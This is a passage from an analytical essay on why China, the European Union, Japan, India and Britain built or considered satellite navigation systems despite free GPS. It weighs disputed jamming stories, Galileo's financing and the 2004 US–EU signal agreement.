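In many retellings, the United States also cut off the ship's GPS. Chen's *After 30 years, China’s BeiDou is a GPS rival* states as fact that the Americans jammed it, and says that China began work on its own system in 1994 with the humiliation still fresh. EurAsian Times' *“Breathing Fire” After Yinhe Embarrassment, China’s Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS* also says that work began in 1994 in response to the incident, but dates the idea to the 1980s. It is unclear who first made the claim about GPS, or when. Without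 a record from the ship, a newspaper's statement three decades later is weak evidence.

The standard American denial does not settle the matter either, because it does not cover 1993, when GPS was officially still under development. *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS*, a US government page, says the United States has never deactivated the system since declaring it operational in 1995.

The claim is technically plausible, though nobody seems to have produced evidence for it. The United States could easily have jammed the ship's GPS from nearby. A jammer and a receiver that are each 20 metres above the water have a clear line of sight for about 37 km, and even a one-watt jammer could disable a commercial receiver at 22 km. The United States could not have used the satellites to single out one ship, because the errors from Selective Availability were too small to matter in the open ocean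 and switching satellites off would have affected users across more than a third of the Earth.

The stronger version, in which the jamming left the ship stranded, is harder to believe. The Yinhe was stuck because no port would take it. Ships had crossed oceans for centuries without GPS, and the older Transit satellites were still working in 1993.

The incident may still have helped Chen and his allies. If the project formally started in 1994, it was approved within months of the incident, which could well have persuaded an official who had resisted it. But by then their proposal was ten years old, and engineers had already tested it in orbit.

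### The missiles near Taiwan

The second claim has a clearer source. In about 2009, a retired senior Chinese officer told a Hong Kong newspaper that the army had suffered an "unforgettable humiliation" in 1996. According to Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, China fired three missiles into the sea about 18.5 km from Taiwan's Keelung military base as a warning. The first hit its target, but the army lost track of the other two and concluded that an unexpected disruption to GPS was the cause. The officer, whom the article does not name, said this led China to decide to build its own global system at any cost. Chan writes that he was the first senior military official to say so.

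American writers have since repeated the story with growing confidence. Wilson attributes it to the retired officer. *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022), an article in a US military journal, states the disruption as fact and says China decided to develop BeiDou after it. *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"* (Goward, 2023), a speech by an American campaigner for backups to GPS, attributes the accusation to China and says that two missiles "were lost". China may only have lost track of the missiles, since the trouble may have been in the equipment reporting their positions. All three versions seem to go back to the same unnamed officer.

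Chan's article also gets some history wrong. It attributes the crisis to Taiwanese president Lee Teng-hui's proposal for "state-to-state" relations, but Lee made that proposal in 1999. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000), a study in the journal International Security, traces the crisis to Lee's visit to Cornell University in 1995. The mistake may be the newspaper's, but it is another reason to be cautious about a memory that surfaced so late.

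This time the American denial covers the date, because the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center says GPS became fully operational on 17 July 1995, eight months before the missile tests of March 1996. US officials have an obvious interest in denying an interruption, but *Frequently Asked Questions About GPS* notes that users around the world record the signals continuously, so a shutdown would have left plenty of evidence. If the satellites above Taiwan had stopped transmitting, surveyors in Japan, South Korea and China itself would have lost the signals too.

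Selective Availability does not fit the story any better. It was a normal part of the civilian signal in 1996, so it would have affected the first missile as much as the other two. Pace and colleagues had also calculated that GPS makes only a modest difference to a Scud-type missile. Such a missile steers mainly by its own instruments, so losing GPS should make it land somewhat further from the target rather than vanish.

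Jamming is again the most plausible method. The power a jammer needs rises with the square of the distance. If one watt is enough at 22 km, then at 220 km it takes

1 W × (220 ÷ 22)² = 100 W

which any warship can supply. A missile high in its flight would also be in view of ships hundreds of kilometres away. There are two difficulties. The United States sent its two carrier groups in response to the exercises and missile tests, so the main force was not waiting for the missiles, though other American ships may have been close enough. And a jammer that strong could have disrupted receivers on airliners and merchant ships around Taiwan, and probably on American vessels as well.

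An ordinary malfunction would explain the story at least as well. A missile's receiver must track very faint signals through violent acceleration and vibration, and it can lose them without enemy interference. A deliberate cut-off from the satellites is very unlikely, and local jamming is possible but unproven.

Whatever happened to the missiles, Millner and colleagues cannot be right that China decided to develop BeiDou after the crisis, because the programme had formally begun at least two years earlier. Wilson reports that the Chinese armed forces had seen reliance on a foreign navigation system as a strategic weakness since at least the mid-1980s, and that the crisis made them more worried about it. The officer was talking about a global system, and the 1996 crisis may have strengthened the case for one. But China did not officially start BeiDou-2 for another nine years, which suggests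 that a lack of funding delayed it.

### Why a false belief would be enough

In the earlier calculation, p is the government's own estimate of the chance of losing GPS. A general who believed the Americans had interfered with his missiles would put p high and argue for Chinese satellites, even if a loose cable had caused the failure. An American official could show him signal records from Japan, but these would not rule out local jamming.

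A Chinese planner who doubted both stories could still have reached the same conclusion from public information. In March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan. Later that month, Clinton issued a new GPS policy that directed the Pentagon to develop ways of denying the signal to enemies. In a war over Taiwan, China's armed forces would be the enemy. Marshall Kaplan, an aerospace engineer at the University of Maryland, told the Taipei Times in 2018, "The Chinese don't want to be subject to something that we can shut off."

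### A partner in Galileo, up to a point

China also tried sharing another system, agreeing in September 2003 to cooperate with the European Union on Galileo. The United States objected to Europe sharing technology with military uses, and was particularly worried that China wanted to become a full member. Europe kept the most sensitive parts to itself. By law, manufacturers must produce the security modules for Galileo's encrypted government service inside the EU. Millner and colleagues say that the EU eventually agreed to end China's involvement.

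China officially started BeiDou-2 in 2005, only two years after joining Galileo, which makes it doubtful that it built a global system because Europe shut it out. It may have expected to be excluded, or it may have wanted both systems from the beginning. Either way, the partnership offered China a part in building Galileo without giving its armed forces the control over satellites that they lacked.

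An earlier agreement with Russia allowed more military use. From 2000, according to Millner and colleagues, China could use GLONASS to guide weapons as well as for ordinary navigation. This did not satisfy China either, but GLONASS had too few working satellites at the time for any planner to rely on it. Neither agreement shows what China would have done if offered a reliable system with real joint control.

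The partnership with Europe ended in a dispute over frequencies. In 2006 or 2007 China planned to put some BeiDou signals on the frequency that Europe had chosen for Galileo's encrypted service. If two restricted signals overlap, neither side can jam the other's without also jamming its own. Europe's earlier dispute with the United States over the M-code, which they settled by agreement in 2004, had much the same cause. In March 2009 China and Europe were still making no concrete progress on their dispute.

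China had three BeiDou-1 satellites in orbit before it signed the Galileo agreement, so Millner and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that taking part in Galileo gave China the technological basis for BeiDou. The strongest argument for foreign help is that BeiDou-2 carried Swiss atomic clocks. Pollpeter and colleagues found no evidence that Chinese manufacturers had tried to copy these clocks, though they could not rule it out.

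### BeiDou in use

For years Chinese users, including soldiers, preferred GPS. BeiDou-1 could serve 800,000 users but had only 120,000 by 2012. Border patrols used it to report their positions and send messages, and apparently switched to GPS when they needed to know exactly where they were. In 2010 GPS still had 95% of the Chinese market for satellite navigation receivers, and China's power stations, banks and transport systems relied on it.

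The government tried to change this with subsidies, cheap loans and purchasing rules that favoured Chinese technology. It also wanted every car navigation system sold in China to work with BeiDou by about 2020. By the end of 2019, more than 70% of Chinese smartphones used BeiDou, according to Millner and colleagues. The government had an easier job than Russia's because foreign chip makers had already begun to support several constellations, at little extra cost. Most of those phones still use GPS too, so GPS lost few users to BeiDou.

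The armed forces have integrated BeiDou widely since at least 2014, including in ballistic and cruise missiles. They also heavily use its text messaging, which works where there is no telephone network. For them, BeiDou has largely removed the dependence that worried planners in the 1980s.

China now offers the open BeiDou signal free worldwide, much as the United States offered GPS to China. Chen describes a campaign of investments, subsidies and donations to get developing countries to use it. By 2022 China had signed agreements on BeiDou with 120 partners under the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad. It had also sought permission to build correction stations across Asia, perhaps 1,000 of them in Southeast Asia alone. These stations make positions more accurate and give Chinese receiver companies a better product to sell.

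As of December 2018, Pakistan was the only foreign country that China allowed to use BeiDou's restricted, encrypted signal, under a military agreement. Saudi Arabia's defence ministry signed a memorandum with China on military use of BeiDou, a draft of which the Saudi consultative assembly approved in July 2019. Both countries have long used American weapons, so BeiDou may be partly insurance against Washington. But China decides who can use the encrypted signal, just as the United States does with GPS.

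A US government advisory board has called GPS "substantially inferior" to BeiDou, according to *China's Navigation System Was Born From Rage. Now It's Winning*, in the Indian newsletter Sharp by Swarajya. The newsletter unfairly compares accuracy of one to three metres for the newest GPS satellites with centimetres for BeiDou. Centimetre accuracy needs corrections, and a surveyor can get it with GPS as well. The newsletter's other points are more persuasive. GPS satellites are 13 years old on average, and China has about ten times as many monitoring stations around the world. BeiDou also has more satellites, even if the official count of 50 is too high.

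In March 2026 Al Jazeera reported rumours that Iran was using BeiDou to aim missiles and drones at Israeli and American forces, and quoted an analyst who called BeiDou's military signal essentially unjammable. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China’s BeiDou is “Unjammable”* (2026), Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, says he would not be surprised if Iran used BeiDou but would be more surprised if it had the military codes. If he is right, Iran can use BeiDou roughly as China once used GPS, without controlling it.

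Humphreys also rejected the idea that nobody can jam BeiDou, saying in RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026) that the United States can do much to interfere with it. In its May 2026 briefing, the Chinese navigation laboratory also warns that national armed forces can jam satellite signals over hundreds of kilometres. Six monitoring stations in Ukraine detected interference nearby but could not be used to identify its source or purpose. The laboratory therefore recommends watching for jammers from low orbit, where a few satellites can cover the whole world and locate a transmitter to within about a kilometre.

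## The European Union: wanting control, industry and a seat at the table

Unlike China, which had to plan for a possible war with the United States, most of the countries behind Galileo were American allies in NATO, and allied armed forces could already use the restricted GPS signal. In the earlier example of a close ally, which used invented numbers, the gain to industry and prestige would have to rise from 2 to 6.5 for a European system to break even. The European Union built one anyway, which makes Galileo the strongest counterexample to the idea that a good free signal keeps rivals out.

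The opening of GPS to civilians seems to have helped start the European effort. *The Politics of Galileo* (Lembke, 2001) reports that Europe had no military pressure for satellite navigation before the 1990s. Citing a European Space Agency (ESA) official, Lembke writes that Europeans had not expected a military system to become available to the public, so they felt little urgency to build their own. Once civilians could use GPS, there was a market for satellite navigation, and European companies wanted a share of it.

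In 1994 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that Europe enter satellite navigation in two stages. The first, EGNOS, uses ground stations and geostationary satellites to correct GPS over Europe and warn users of faults. The second would be a separate global system. If the free GPS signal had been enough for Europe, the Commission would probably have planned only a supplement like EGNOS.

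### What the Commission said it wanted

The European Commission proposed the global system on 10 February 1999. In *Galileo* (1999), it saw "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" in leaving safety-critical navigation outside European control. It also worried that Washington might introduce a fee after European airlines and telephone networks had come to depend on GPS. Europe could then hardly refuse to pay, and it might not be able to develop an alternative quickly. Pace and colleagues had argued that a free signal removes the incentive to compete, but the Commission questioned how long the signal would stay free.

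Officials also wanted work for European industry. They estimated the potential world market at €40 billion by 2005 and feared that European companies would fall behind without equal access to the system's technology. They expected construction to support 20,000 jobs and operation another 2,000.

GPS also worked poorly in city streets and in the far north, and nobody guaranteed it. Nardon explains in *Galileo and GPS* that users of a free signal sign no contract, so an airline that loses GPS cannot claim compensation from the US government. Insurers were starting to demand that somebody accept liability. Galileo's operator was to sell a guaranteed service with liability cover, while the basic signal would be free for as long as the American one was.

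The Commission wanted Galileo to be a civilian system, unlike GPS and GLONASS. Europe objected to another government being able to cut off its access to satellite navigation, but it planned to have the same power itself. Under the same proposal, it had to be possible to deny Galileo to enemy forces in a war, and only authorised subscribers would keep the restricted service at times of serious tension.

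### Motives behind the official ones

Hein represented Germany in the Commission's study groups from 2000 and later headed ESA's department for the further development of Galileo. In *Inside Galileo*, he writes that several of the official arguments for the system were misconceived or greatly exaggerated, and that the economic forecasts owed more to political necessity than to analysis. The only two arguments that seemed sound to him were breaking the GPS monopoly and getting Europe into the front rank of high technology.

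The job forecasts give some support to his scepticism. In a later memorandum, reprinted in Times Higher Education, the Commission expected Galileo to create about 100,000 jobs, although this figure may include jobs at companies that use the signal as well as at those that build the system.

A military motive is harder to document because officials avoided the subject. Lembke found that some people in the Commission were interested in Galileo's military potential. Güney (2008) reports in *Galileo* that the EU first officially acknowledged a possible military use in May 2007. Yet Hein says that engineers developed the restricted signal to a near-military specification, while officials deliberately left the armed forces off the list of intended users.

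The member states also disagreed with each other. France, Italy and Spain saw Galileo as a strategic public service and wanted an early commitment. Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden wanted private investors involved from the start, and opposed military use because it might scare those investors away.

The Balkan wars probably helped the project, though it is hard to say how much. Lembke lists conflicts near Europe's borders as one reason for European interest but does not explain the connection. NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo began six weeks after the 1999 proposal, so it cannot have prompted the proposal, but it may have made approval easier. EU transport ministers agreed to a first phase of studies on 17 June, a week after the bombing ended.

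Cost was not much of an obstacle for governments of this size. Neil Kinnock, then transport commissioner, told FlightGlobal that the investment of less than €3 billion was bearable because 15 countries would spread it over ten years:

€3,000 million ÷ 15 countries ÷ 10 years = €20 million per country per year

Commission officials often compared Galileo's cost to that of about 100 km of high-speed railway. In the earlier calculation, the cost (C) was small enough that even modest political and industrial gains could justify the project.

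### The request for a share in GPS

Before proposing its own system, the Commission tried to share the American one. It wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a full role in designing, operating and controlling the next generation of satellites, and a fair chance for European companies. American and European officials discussed this in May, July and November 1998.

The United States would not consider joint ownership or a full European role in controlling the 24 basic GPS satellites, mainly for military reasons. It offered a smaller role if Europe first accepted GPS as the global standard. Europe could then take part in modernising GPS and have an "appropriate" role in civilian operations. The United States would also consider stating that it intended to keep the signal free, end Selective Availability, and give notice before withdrawing the service.

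Russia, by contrast, offered joint ownership and management of a system based on GLONASS. The Commission was interested in Russia's experience and radio frequencies but recommended that Europe build Galileo, with Russia as a possible partner.

A real share in GPS might have changed this, but James Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, doubts it. In *Galileo and GPS* (2004), he argues that the basic reason for Galileo was political and reflected some distrust of the United States. An older dispute helps explain the distrust. Nardon recalls that in the 1960s the United States routinely let Europeans use its rockets. But when it agreed to launch one European satellite only if the satellite was not used commercially, European governments decided to build their own rocket, Ariane.

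### Whether the better signal came too late

Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000 without getting Europe to adopt GPS as its standard. Berger and Lane had told him that ending it might discourage Galileo, and Lewis also believes the threat of Galileo was part of the reason he did so.

When the decision came, Europe had committed so little money that governments could have written it off and stopped the project. ESA's *The European Space Agency and the European Commission sign contracts* (1999) put the whole project at about €2.7 billion, of which ministers had allocated €80 million, or 3%, for the first studies.

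Six months after Clinton's announcement, the Commission still wanted Europe to have its own satellites, calling them "a prerequisite for the EU's independence", according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*. In December 2000 the transport ministers postponed a firm commitment, which Lembke attributes to concerns about funding and future revenue, security, and the legal structure for managing the system. The better free signal may have added to the doubts about revenue, since fewer people would pay for extra accuracy, but it gave Europe no control over GPS.

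Ending the degradation therefore did little to address Europe's main concern. If the United States had ended it in 1995, as the National Research Council advised, Europe would have had one less complaint and the lobby for Galileo might have been weaker, but Europe would still have had no say over the satellites. Clinton had also ordered the Pentagon to keep the ability to restore the degradation, which Hein mentions as a continuing worry. Hein also writes that the United States degraded GPS during the Gulf War, but it actually turned the degradation off. As in China, misremembering what happened may have added to a reasonable fear.

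### The American case and the Wolfowitz letter

Many Americans did not believe the official reason for Galileo. Lewis writes that they saw no chance that Washington would shut off GPS for its own allies, and therefore suspected that Europe wanted a commercial advantage or some control over American military activity. Nardon, a French researcher, also thought a shutdown very unlikely, because it would hurt the American economy too. She argued that nobody could turn GPS off over a limited area. This is true of the satellites, but GPS signals can be jammed locally.

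The argument that Galileo would duplicate GPS was a good one as far as ordinary users were concerned. They already had a free signal, the United States was planning to improve it, and EGNOS would correct it over Europe. Kosovo had also shown how poorly equipped many European armed forces were, and Washington wanted its allies to spend their money on better equipment. The argument was weaker on reliability, because GPS modernisation was too slow and uncertain to make Galileo clearly unnecessary, as Lewis admits, and a technical failure in the only working system could have affected the whole world.

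The most serious American objection was that Galileo could endanger military signals. If Galileo used the frequencies planned for the Pentagon's new M-code, it might interfere with that signal. An enemy could also navigate by Galileo, and American forces could not jam it on those frequencies without jamming M-code too.

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defence ministers that an overlap would "significantly complicate our ability to ensure availability of critical GPS services", according to Space Daily's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). He asked them to raise the matter with their transport ministers, who were to meet on 7 December, and to find out whether the EU planned military features for Galileo.

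In the passages in Space Daily, Wolfowitz asks Europe to keep Galileo out of the M-code's frequencies and says he believes the two sides can find acceptable solutions. The passages do not support Güney's claim that Wolfowitz demanded that Europe abandon the project.

The transport ministers failed to agree on 7 December, and an EU summit a week later put the decision off until March. Loyola de Palacio, who had succeeded Kinnock as transport commissioner, complained publicly that American pressure had increased since the attacks of 11 September. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that Europe would become an "American vassal" if it did not fund Galileo. Lewis takes this phrase from press reports, so Chirac's exact words may have differed.

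The ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002. The letter may have contributed to their hesitation in December, and resentment of it may have helped Galileo in March. Lewis notes that American appeals to European defence ministries often backfired, partly because most of them had less influence over civilian policy than the Pentagon has. But disagreements within Europe probably mattered more. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) attributes the decision's 15-month delay to member states' negotiations over military use and private funding. ESA's members then argued about their shares of the work until May 2003.

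### The agreement of 2004

The EU authorised talks with the United States in September 1999, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)640* (2004). Washington first argued that Galileo was unnecessary, then that it should be a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 Washington accepted that it could not stop a determined Europe and concentrated on making the two systems compatible.

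The solution was a signal design called a binary offset carrier, or BOC. The transmitter multiplies the ranging code by a fast square wave, which moves the signal's power away from the central frequency into two bands, one on each side. In the notation BOC(m, n), the square wave has a frequency of m × 1.023 MHz and the code runs at n × 1.023 million digits a second. The M-code is BOC(10, 5), so its two main bands lie at

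10.23 ± 5.115 MHz, or about 5.1 to 15.3 MHz from the centre

For the open Galileo signal, the two sides agreed on BOC(1, 1), whose main bands lie at

1.023 ± 1.023 MHz, or 0 to about 2.0 MHz from the centre

This leaves a gap of about 3 MHz on each side. American forces can jam the middle, which blocks the open signals of both systems, and still use the M-code. Galileo's restricted signal is strongest further out, about 15.3 MHz from the centre.

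In return, the United States agreed to use the same design for a future civilian GPS signal. According to Lewis, it accepted the European signal structure as the international standard in exchange for protecting the M-code. De Palacio said the deal would let Galileo become "the world standard", according to the European Commission's *Galileo GPS Agreement* (2004). Device makers gained the most from the common design because one receiver could easily use both systems.

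Both sides signed the agreement on 26 June 2004, but it fully entered into force only on 12 December 2011, according to the United Nations' *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS*. The European Union's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011) requires each side to try to provide its open signal without direct fees, to publish enough information for anyone to build receivers, and to consult the other before requiring people to use a particular system. The last rule addressed an American fear that Europe would force airlines or truck drivers to use Galileo to fund it.

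Europe's main concession was to accept limits on its signals for the sake of American military operations. The agreement requires both systems to meet joint security criteria, and its rule against interference does not apply locally in areas of military operations. The United States gave up its hope that GPS would be the only standard and accepted an independent European system.

Europe also gained a small say in the future of GPS. Either side must notify the other if it wants to change the agreed signals. The other side then has three months to raise concerns about security or interference, and if it raises any, the two must consult. In 1998, Washington had been willing only to consider a European role in modernising GPS. By 2004, with a rival system under development, Europe had a treaty right to be consulted. It still could not prevent the United States from jamming or switching off the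 open signal.

### Why private investors would not pay

The Commission knew from the beginning that free GPS was a problem for financing. In 1999 it called the idea of leaving Galileo entirely to the private sector "illusory". Even so, it hoped that companies would pay a large part. In November 2000 it estimated the cost at €3.33 billion, with €1.8 billion from public funds, and said that Galileo would need no subsidies from 2007. The member states later decided that private investors should pay at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying the constellation:

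⅔ × €2,150 million ≈ €1,430 million

The companies would receive a concession, meaning the right to run Galileo and collect its revenue for a number of years. They would have to cover operating costs of about €220 million a year.

Galileo's operator could not charge for the basic signal, because anyone could use GPS instead. The Commission had considered a levy of €20 on every satellite navigation receiver sold in the EU, which might have raised €140 million to €205 million a year. But the levy would have taxed GPS users to pay for Galileo, and it needed legislation. The operator could still sell extras, such as more accurate encrypted signals, guaranteed service for aircraft and ships, and the restricted signal for governments.

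Forecasts for these sales varied widely. Lewis cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers study in which Galileo would earn about $13 billion by 2020 and have a positive cash flow after three years of operation. Nardon cites the firm's November 2001 report, which concluded that an adequate return was very unlikely. Both could be right, because a company can cover its running costs without earning back the price of its satellites. The planned next generation of GPS made the outlook worse, since it would offer some equivalent services free.

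The bidding process also went badly. The EU and ESA set up a joint body to choose a concession holder, and it issued the first tender documents in April 2004. Two groups of companies competed until May 2005, when they proposed a joint bid. The joint body agreed, which ended the competition. Member states then blocked the talks for the second half of 2005 while they argued over the make-up of the merged group and where to put its headquarters and control centres. A mediator settled the dispute by dividing the work between countries. According to the European Court of Auditors, the delay and the deal added €103 million to the cost.

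Negotiations finally began in January 2006 and stalled a year later over who should bear three risks. The companies did not want to depend on uncertain sales. They also did not want responsibility for faults in satellites that ESA had designed and that carried new atomic clocks nobody had tested in space. And no insurance model existed for claims by third parties, such as the victims of an accident caused by a Galileo error.

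The companies therefore wanted the EU to guarantee their income. This removed most of the benefit of private finance, because taxpayers would carry the risk and still pay the companies' interest and profits. The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) compares this with using public money to buy the whole constellation and then hiring a private operator. The figures are in billions of euros.

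| | Continue with the merged group | Buy all 30 satellites publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending, 2007–2013 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Payments for operation, maintenance and interest on replacement satellites, to 2030 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Payments for private debt and investors' returns, to 2030 | 3–4 | 0.5–1 |
| Total public commitment | 11–12 | 9–10 |
| Expected start of full service | Mid-2014 | End of 2012 |

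Buying the system with public money required another €1 billion by 2013 but saved about €2 billion over the whole period. In May 2007 the Commission recommended ending the negotiations, and in November the member states agreed to fund Galileo entirely from the EU budget. The estimated cost of building it had risen from €3.33 billion to €5.58 billion, and the public share from €1.8 billion to the full amount. The programme was five years behind schedule.

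The Commission mainly blamed the companies for failing to agree with each other. The auditors blamed the Commission for preparing poorly, noting that it had never worked out what an ordinary public purchase would cost. Both criticisms seem fair, but better management would not have made people pay for a signal they could get free. Free GPS did deter investors, as we would expect from the earlier argument about private competitors.

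Governments continued with Galileo after the private plan collapsed, although they could have cancelled it and kept EGNOS. The Commission argued that cancelling would leave Europe "the only major economy without such a strategic asset" and dependent on foreign military systems for vital services. It also pointed to the €2.5 billion Europe had already spent, though past spending is a poor reason to spend more. The decision to continue is good evidence that governments wanted more than a profitable business. Their quarrels over headquarters and control centres suggest that they wanted contracts for their own companies as well as control.

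### In service

ESA had expected Galileo to start operating in 2005, but its first services began in December 2016. The EU set aside about €7 billion for Galileo and EGNOS in its budget for 2014 to 2020, and about €9 billion for 2021 to 2027. Including earlier spending, the two systems' total is more than €20 billion.

European control did not guarantee reliable service. Galileo's navigation and timing services were down for almost a week from 11 July 2019, after equipment for calculating orbits and clock corrections malfunctioned at both control centres. The satellites kept transmitting, but their data messages went out of date, so they were no longer reliable. Most users probably noticed little, because phones that use Galileo also use GPS. The failure supports Nardon's argument for having two independent systems, although she had expected Galileo to be the backup.

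According to Hein, many European armed forces at first saw the restricted signal, the Public Regulated Service, as an expensive duplicate of GPS's restricted signal. That view has become harder to defend as Europe rearms and worries more about its security. Access depends on EU governments, and Britain lost its place in the service when it left the Union.

Hein questions the costly national systems for managing the keys, since a receiver can track the restricted signal to some extent without a key, though the encryption still helps prevent forgery. He also thinks the EU should officially recognise Galileo as both civilian and military, as the operators of the other global systems do with theirs. Most member states already have plans that give the armed forces the final say over navigation in a crisis.

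Europe had its own satellites but still relied on foreign rockets. It launched many of the satellites on Russian Soyuz rockets until Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that arrangement. Europe's new rocket, Ariane 6, was late, so the four Galileo satellites launched in 2024 flew on American Falcon 9 rockets. Ariane 6 first carried Galileo satellites on 17 December 2025, when it launched two from French Guiana.

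## Who did not build a global system, and what the rivals changed

Russia, China and the European Union built rivals even though GPS was free, so it would be unfair to judge from them alone whether a free signal deters rivals. Most governments never tried to build a global system, but this is weak evidence that free GPS deterred them, because many could not have afforded one however much they distrusted Washington. Countries that had the money or the engineers are more useful cases. Japan and India built regional systems, South Korea is building one, and Britain planned a global system but dropped it. Australia and Canada have relied on GPS and helped to improve it.

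Regional systems are cheaper because their orbits let them use fewer satellites. A satellite that takes exactly one day to circle the Earth stays over the same part of the world. Seven or eight of these can keep at least four in view of one region, while a global system needs about 24 satellites in lower orbits.

### Japan's supplement becomes a backup

Tall buildings and mountains hide satellites that are low in the sky. Japanese planners therefore chose orbits that keep each satellite more than 70 degrees above the horizon for over eight hours a day, so that three can take turns overhead. They named the system the Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS) and the satellites Michibiki. To a receiver, each one works like an extra GPS satellite. The trade newspaper SpaceNews reported in 2013 that GPS alone gave precise positions in Japan 90% of the time, and that the government expected QZSS to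 raise this to 99.8%.

Japan first wanted companies to share the cost, but a large commercial consortium pulled out in the mid-2000s. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda committed public money on 30 September 2011. According to SpaceNews, four satellites would cost 170 billion yen, about $2.2 billion at the time, and seven would cost 260 billion. Four were enough to improve GPS around the clock, but Japan needed seven to find positions without it. The extra price of independence was therefore

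260 − 170 = 90 billion yen ≈ $1.2 billion

Takafumi Matsui, deputy chairman of a Japanese government committee on space policy, said Japan needed a backup in case GPS became unavailable while China was fielding its own system. The government's QZSS website gives a milder reason, that too few GPS satellites were in view for a stable service, but it also says that seven satellites will allow positioning with QZSS alone.

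Japan's four-satellite service began in November 2018. Japan planned to have seven satellites by March 2026, but it lost the fifth Michibiki satellite when an H3 rocket failed in December 2025, as *Japanese H3 rocket fails during launch of navigation satellite* (2025) reported. Five satellites were in service when Michibiki No. 7 launched on 11 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan launches H3 rocket carrying positioning satellite* (2026), and JAXA's *Launch result of MICHIBIKI No. 7, Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZS-7)* (2026) confirms that it reached the planned orbit. Japan will have at most six in service until it replaces the lost satellite. The government still wants eleven by the late 2030s, partly as a backup and partly for better satellite geometry, according to GPS World's *The status of QZSS*.

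Japan has stayed close to the United States while building its own system. Two Michibiki satellites carry American sensors that watch other objects in high orbit, and the US Space Force operates the sensors, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2026). Since April 2024 Japan has also broadcast cryptographic signatures for the data on GPS and Galileo signals, similar to those Galileo broadcasts itself. Japan is still paying for a system that could work without GPS in its own region, even though it has a defence treaty with the United States and can use GPS for free.

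### India and the Kargil story

India approved a seven-satellite regional system in 2006, now called NavIC. It covers India and about 1,500 km beyond, with an open signal for civilians and an encrypted one for the security services. The budget rose from an initial 14.2 billion rupees to 32.6 billion ($528 million) by 2014, according to *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* (Singh, 2018).

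Indian newspapers usually trace NavIC to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. According to ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India's answer to GPS*, India asked the United States for GPS data on enemy locations, and the United States refused.

That account can't be right as worded, because GPS satellites only broadcast, so the United States had no GPS data on where Pakistani soldiers were. India may have asked for satellite photographs instead, in which case having its own navigation satellites would not have helped. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* makes the vaguer claim that Washington reportedly denied India "vital satellite information", citing a Times of India article from April 2014, almost fifteen years after the war.

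The open signal was working. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012) describes Indian pilots in older MiG-21s using stopwatches and GPS receivers to bomb at night. Other crews switched from manual dive bombing to GPS-aided bombing, which was more accurate and let them fly at safer heights. The headline of Chauhan's interview with a retired Indian air commander, *'GPS fixed in fighter aircraft for 1st time in Kargil war'*, also points to wartime use.

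It is more plausible that the United States refused India the restricted signal. Selective Availability was still on, and in that terrain even a near miss did little damage, so Indian commanders had good reason to want a more accurate signal. India was not an American ally, and the United States had sanctioned it the year before over its nuclear tests. But there seems to be no public record of such a request. Lele, an Indian defence analyst and retired air force officer, found no official open-source information about any denial, only references in the media (Lele 2016).

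The timing also fits only loosely, since the government approved the system seven years after the war. As in China, belief in a past refusal could have helped the project whether or not the refusal happened. Indian officials also worried more generally about being cut off. The Chennai Centre for China Studies quotes S. Ramakrishnan, who directed one of India's main space centres, as saying that "some countries can deny you the service in times of conflict".

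India has struggled to turn this worry into a working system. All three Swiss atomic clocks on the first satellite failed, and its replacement got stuck inside the rocket's nose cone in 2017. Government auditors found that the space agency had spent about $500,000 on seven modems that could not do the job. Another satellite failed to reach its orbit in 2025. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) reported that only three satellites were left after one more clock stopped in 2026. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to solve for its four unknowns, so NavIC could no longer give a full position on its own.

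India launched another satellite on 30 October 2026, which should restore the minimum of four satellites. V. Narayanan, the head of India's space agency, said civilian service would take longer because it needs the complete constellation (*NVS-03 to strengthen navigation, but entire constellation best for full service*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Lele told ThePrint that India's armed forces are relying on GPS and GLONASS in the meantime.

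India started building NavIC even though GPS was free, but free GPS probably made the delays easier to tolerate. An Indian driver whose phone receives four other systems hardly notices when NavIC fails, so few voters complain. Free GPS seems to have had the same effect in Russia in the 1990s.

### Britain rejects access without control

Britain had spent £1.2 billion on Galileo when it decided to leave the European Union. According to the British news site Reaction, the EU was willing to let Britain use Galileo's restricted signal but not to let it take an active part in developing the signal. The Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018) reported that British security officials had concluded that the armed forces should not use an encrypted signal unless Britain was fully involved in developing it. In December 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May gave up the signal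 and said Britain would explore building its own global system.

At the same time, her government said it would keep working with the United States on access to military GPS. Britain doesn't control GPS either, so its objection to Galileo cannot have been only about control. It seems to have judged the risk of relying on a system by which foreign government controlled it. Britain had taken part in developing GPS since 1978 and had long used it with American forces. It was also leaving the EU in the middle of an angry negotiation, and British companies stood to lose Galileo contracts.

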